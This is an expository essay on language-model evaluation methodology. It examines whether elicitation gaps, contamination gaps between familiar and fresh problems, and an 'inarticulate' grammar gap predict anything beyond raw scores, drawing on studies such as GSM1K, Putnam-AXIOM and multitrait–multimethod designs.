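An elicitation gap is much like the gain in a dynamic test. The research on children suggests that testing with help is worthwhile, especially when unaided scores are near zero, but it gives little reason to prefer the gain to the aided score. The comparison has a limit, because researchers can sample children from a large population and expect the results to hold for similar children. Most of the leading language models, by contrast, come from a few companies that often use similar methods, and the next generation may not resemble the last.

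## Whether gaps between language-model scores predict anything further

Researchers could test whether the gap between a child's two scores predicts anything because they had hundreds of children to compare. AI evaluators can run the same test on language models, but they have far fewer models to compare, and many of those are closely related.

### What a test of prediction needs

To test whether the gap predicts anything further, the evaluator needs an outcome from outside the two runs, such as how many software bugs each model later fixes at a company. If the outcome is another benchmark run with the same better prompt, it may correlate with the gap only because both depend on how well a model handles that prompt. The evaluator also has to compare models with the same lower score, because the gap often correlates with that score, and control for general ability, because strong models tend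 to do well on everything.

Even then, the gap might predict well only because the higher score does, since adding either one to the lower score improves a linear prediction by the same amount. Comparing models with the same higher score is more informative. Suppose two models reach 70% with a better prompt, one from 60% and the other from 40%. The model that started at 60% should do at least as well on the later outcome if only general ability matters, but the model that started at 40% should do better if a large gap is a sign of more ability still to come. In that second case, the lower score would have a negative coefficient in a regression of the outcome on both scores.

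Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, used a good design for a different question, which was whether a translated English benchmark can stand in for a test written in the local language. They took machine translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and compared them with local tests, such as Swedish entrance and licensing exams, in seven pairings across five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each pairing, they fitted two regressions to the scores of 29 models:

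local score = a + b·log(model size) + c·reading score

local score = a + b·log(model size) + c·reading score + d·translated score

The reading score comes from a comprehension test in the same language. If the second equation predicts significantly better than the first, the translated score contains predictive information that size and command of the language don't.

With only 29 models, a few unusual ones could produce such a result. Thellmann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 5,000 random resamples of the models, and again after leaving out each of 17 model families in turn. They called an effect robust only if it passed every check. Four of the seven effects passed, two were marginal, and one was not significant even before these checks. The effect for the Danish citizenship test, for example, lost significance when the Llama, Qwen or Cohere family was left out. An analysis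 of gaps would need such checks at least as much, since a single Llama model was involved in nearly all the reversals that Li and Ni found.

The added share of variance can mislead because it doesn't show how much the other predictors left unexplained. On Estonian school exams, the other predictors explained 95.4% of the variation. The translated score explained only 2.4% more, but that was about half of what was left. On questions about Swedish people and events, it explained 3.5% more, which was not significant (p = 0.242). That p-value implies that the other predictors left about 64% unexplained, so the translated score accounted for only about a twentieth of that.

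Thellmann and colleagues tested a single score, not a gap. To test an elicitation gap, an evaluator could put the lower score and a measure of general ability in the first equation, then add the gap in the second. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so the measure of general ability might have to be an index based on other benchmarks instead of model size. There seems to be no published study that tests an elicitation gap this way, although a brief search could easily have missed one.

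Such a study would need many models. With 29 models and three controls (size, general ability and the lower score), the gap's partial correlation with the outcome would have to be about 0.39 to be significant. For an 80% chance of significance, it would have to be about 0.53. If the gap's reliability is 0.50, noise shrinks its correlations by about 30%, so the true correlation would have to be roughly 0.74. Detecting a more plausible observed correlation of 0.3 would take almost 90 models.

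### Familiar and fresh problems

Researchers have done more to check the gap between familiar and fresh problems against outside evidence. An early version came from Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*. They rewrote problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, as short programs that generate new versions. One problem asks for the probability that the two Es in a random arrangement of "SIXTEEN" are not next to each other, and its program changes the word. A model's static accuracy is its score on the original problems. Its functional accuracy is the share of problems that it solves in the original and in all three new versions. The reasoning gap is

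reasoning gap = 100 × (static accuracy − functional accuracy) / static accuracy

GPT-4 solved 25.98% of the problems in their original form and 10.82% in all four forms. Its gap, the drop as a share of the original score, was therefore 58.35%. This was the smallest gap in the study, and the largest was 80.31%. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0% as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorisation.

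Solving all four versions of a problem is harder than solving one, even for a model that has memorised nothing. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each version of every problem, its functional accuracy would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, and its gap would be 49%. Its gap would grow with each new version, from 20% with one to 36% with two and 49% with three. The gaps in the study were already close to their final size with one new version and hardly grew after the second. The models therefore seem to have failed consistently on particular problems rather than at random.

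The gap was also too small in one respect. Of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in every form, 239 had no new versions because the researchers couldn't find a way to vary them. Without these, GPT-4 solved 302 of 1,060 problems in every form, a gap of about 72%.

As with the gaps in MemoReason, a gap of 0 doesn't show that a model reasons well. A model that can do only the simplest sums may do them equally well with any numbers. Srivastava and colleagues partly allow for this, since their stated aim is to combine the highest accuracy with a gap near 0.

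Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1K, a set of 1,205 new problems that resemble those in GSM8K. They found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1K than on GSM8K. They also looked for a sign of memorisation that doesn't depend on right answers, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it has seen in training. The models that assigned higher probability to the questions also tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

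This correlation is some of the best evidence that a gap between scores measures what it is supposed to. Probability and accuracy are different measurements, so chance errors in the scores can't produce the correlation. Still, it accounts for only 36% of the variation in the models' ranks. Models may also assign GSM8K a high probability because they were trained on a lot of similar mathematics, or because they are better at predicting text in general. A more specific sign would be how much more probability a model assigns to the old questions than to the new ones.

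Zhang and colleagues took care to make the new problems no harder than the old. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a set of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text older than GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets. However, such early models solve very few of these problems, so they would show almost no gap even if the new set were harder.

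The strongest models also had little or no gap. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of memorisation, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had protected only its largest model from contaminated data. They suspected that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they were trained on the old ones. A gap near zero could therefore mean that a model wasn't trained on the test problems, that it was trained on them but could have solved them anyway, or that it can hardly solve any of them. A model with a large gap isn't necessarily weak. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times larger.

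Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, applied the method to much harder problems, from a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. They varied 100 of the problems and compared 21 models on both versions. Here are five of them:

| Model | Original problems | Varied problems | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B (base) | 9% | 9% | 0 |
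| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | 8 |

(The paper's abstract gives a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, which doesn't match its full results.)

Mistral has a smaller gap than Claude but solves only a quarter as many problems. The seven models that scored below 10% on the originals had an average gap of 1.4 points, while the other 14 had an average gap of 6.0. This difference probably arises largely because a model can't lose more points than it scored on the originals.

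Gulati and colleagues also caused contamination on purpose, which provides evidence that correlations between models can't. They trained a model until it had largely memorised the original problems. Its score on these rose from 23% to 80%, while its score on the varied problems rose from 12% to 33%. The gap grew from 11 points to 47, so exposure to a test can produce a large gap. This makes exposure a more believable explanation for the smaller gaps of other models, but doesn't show that it caused them.

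The experiment also shows that the gap isn't a precise measure of memorisation. In 63 of the 100 varied problems, the researchers changed only the wording and variable names, so the answer stayed the same. A model that recalled 80% of the answers regardless of wording would have got about 50 of these 63 right. The trained model got only 33 of all 100 right, so its recall must have depended partly on the exact wording. But some of its 21-point gain on the varied problems may have come from remembered answers. If so, memorisation raised the lower score too, and the gap understates how much the model had memorised.

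Newer work hasn't made the cause of these gaps much clearer. In the MemoReason experiment with invented names, models rarely made mistakes that matched the real answers. The studies in this group test what the gap is a sign of, but none tests whether it improves a prediction of how well models do at some other task. It is therefore still unknown whether anyone who has the score on fresh problems also needs the gap.

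### Grammar that models know but do not state

The "inarticulate gap" looks like a promising test of claim (c), that the gap is a trait that differs between models, because researchers measured it in many models and 101 languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* defines this gap as a model's accuracy on a direct test minus its accuracy when prompted to say which of two sentences is correct. The direct test compares the probabilities the model gives to sentences such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The gaps below are for models that have finished training.

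In the seven languages with the most text online, the gap shrank from 22.8 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 3.8 for the largest. In the 36 languages with the least text, it stayed small at every size, going from 3.5 points to 4.7. The largest model scored only 61.7% on the direct test in those 36 languages, and guessing gives 50%, so its gap could hardly exceed 12 points. In the seven languages with the most text, it scored 95.2% and could have had a gap of 45 points.

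The correlation of 0.412 between model families, from the first section, shows only that languages with large gaps in one family tend to have large gaps in another. This could be because all the models trained on similar amounts of text in each language and score near chance in the same languages. The correlation of 0.603 between the gaps before and after the later stages of training is also calculated across languages. To support claim (c), researchers would have to compare models instead, and test whether those with the largest gaps in Finnish also have the largest gaps in Hindi.

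Models differ in their average gaps. The table shows averages over all 101 languages for the largest model from each family. The last column is another gap, the gain on the direct test from adding a short introduction in the language of the sentences.

| Model | Direct test | When asked | Inarticulate gap | Gain from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.19% | 57.31% | 21.88 | 2.88 |
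| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.61% | 54.77% | 19.84 | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.14% | 68.67% | 9.47 | 2.22 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.46% | 74.02% | 5.44 | 2.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.44% | 80.48% | 1.96 | 2.45 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.09% | 82.33% | −6.24 | 1.97 |

Across these six models, the inarticulate gap has a correlation of −0.97 with accuracy when asked, so it is almost the same measurement with the sign reversed. The two smallest models also have by far the largest gaps, and the gap shrinks with size within the Gemma 3 family, so the differences between families may mostly reflect size. Gemma 4's negative gap can't be an amount of unstated knowledge. Before the later stages of training, it scored 85.56% on the direct test and 84.38% when asked. Its gap became negative mainly because its direct score then fell by 9.5 points.

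### Whether gaps from different methods agree

If models differ in how much ability they leave unshown, gaps from different methods should rank them in a similar order. A factor model tests whether a single hidden quantity can account for the correlations among several measurements. If T is a model's tendency to leave ability unshown, then

gap found by method m = average gap for m + λₘ·T + error

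Here λₘ is how strongly method m reflects T. If every gap and T have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two gaps should be the product of their λs. For example, gaps from two methods with λs of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. With three methods, an evaluator can nearly always find three λs that reproduce the three correlations exactly, so the model is hard to refute. With four methods, there are six correlations and only four λs, so an evaluator can test the model.

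Even a good fit wouldn't show what T is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that factor models of benchmark scores often recover model size instead of a capability. It proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. Using this structure removed a dominant factor that seemed to stand for size, and it predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a scaling-law approach did.

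The same correction could matter a lot for gaps. Suppose gaps from two methods correlate at 0.6, but each correlates at −0.7 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation would be only

(0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.22

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a related design in 1959, the multitrait–multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure several traits by several methods. An evaluator could measure gaps in mathematics and coding, using both a better prompt and a larger token budget. The pattern of correlations between models' gaps would help to distinguish three explanations:

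| Pair of gaps | Unshown ability in one subject | General trait of the model | Effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different methods | high | high | low |
| Different subjects, same method | low | high | high |
| Different subjects and methods | low | high | low |

The general level of scores can distort these correlations. *EviDial* (2026) applies the design to assessments of depression, with nine symptoms as the traits and five protocols as the methods. Measurements of the same symptom by different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, and measurements of different symptoms by the same protocol at 0.309. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average score, these correlations fell to 0.620 and −0.069. Subtracting averages lowers correlations somewhat in any case, so the negative figure should be read with caution, but much of the apparent agreement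 between symptoms came from participants' overall levels. In a study of models, differences in size or general ability could raise correlations in the same way.

A gap can also correlate with another gap, or with another measure, because both are calculated from the same score. If an evaluator subtracts one standard run from two elicited scores, a standard score that is low by chance widens both gaps. Even if all three scores were unrelated, with equal spread, the two gaps would correlate at 0.5. Sharing a score can also produce a negative correlation. The grammar study reports that languages with a larger inarticulate gap tend to lose less direct accuracy in the later stages of training, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.58 in four of the six families. The direct score after training is added in the gap and subtracted in the loss, so the subtraction alone would produce some negative correlation.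 Using a separate standard run for each gap would remove the shared chance error, but the evaluator would still have to control for real differences in the lower score.

The evidence so far gives little sign that gaps measured by different methods agree. In AISI's experiments, newer models tended to gain more from a larger budget on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but less from ten short runs. In the grammar study, inarticulate gaps ranged over 28 points, while the introduction in the local language raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points. The average scores in that study have standard errors of up to half a point, so it is doubtful whether the six models differ in this second gap at all. Neither study was designed to compare methods in this way, and six models are too few to show whether the methods agree.

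Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a multitrait–multimethod framework that splits any observed change in a language model's output into trait effects, method effects and random error. If a model's answers shift when researchers translate a question but not when they paraphrase it, the framework attributes the shift to translation. If the answers shift under every kind of change, it attributes the shifts to instability, which it treats as a trait.

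The framework would be hard to apply to elicitation gaps. It represents answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, but in arithmetic or code, changing one character can make a right answer wrong. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore exclude arithmetic, formal logic and programming, and evaluators calculate many elicitation gaps on these tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues' matrix also pairs each method with only one trait, whereas Campbell and Fiske's design needs every trait measured by every method to separate the effects of trait and method.

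But instability is a serious alternative explanation for any agreement researchers might find between gaps measured by different methods. If a model's score varies widely from prompt to prompt, its best score will tend to be high and its worst low, so several methods will tend to find large gaps. Those gaps could agree without measuring unshown ability.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should define a capability by its expected relations to other capabilities and tasks, a "nomological network", before they design a benchmark for it. They can then test those relations, which is easier with language models than with people because the same model can take any number of tests. For gaps between scores, the network would have to distinguish instability from ability that a model has but doesn't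 show. If a model is merely unstable, switching between prompts of similar quality should lower its score about as often as raise it, and any gains should mostly disappear on new tasks. If it has ability that it doesn't show, methods that remove a known obstacle should raise its score consistently, and the gains should carry over to new tasks.
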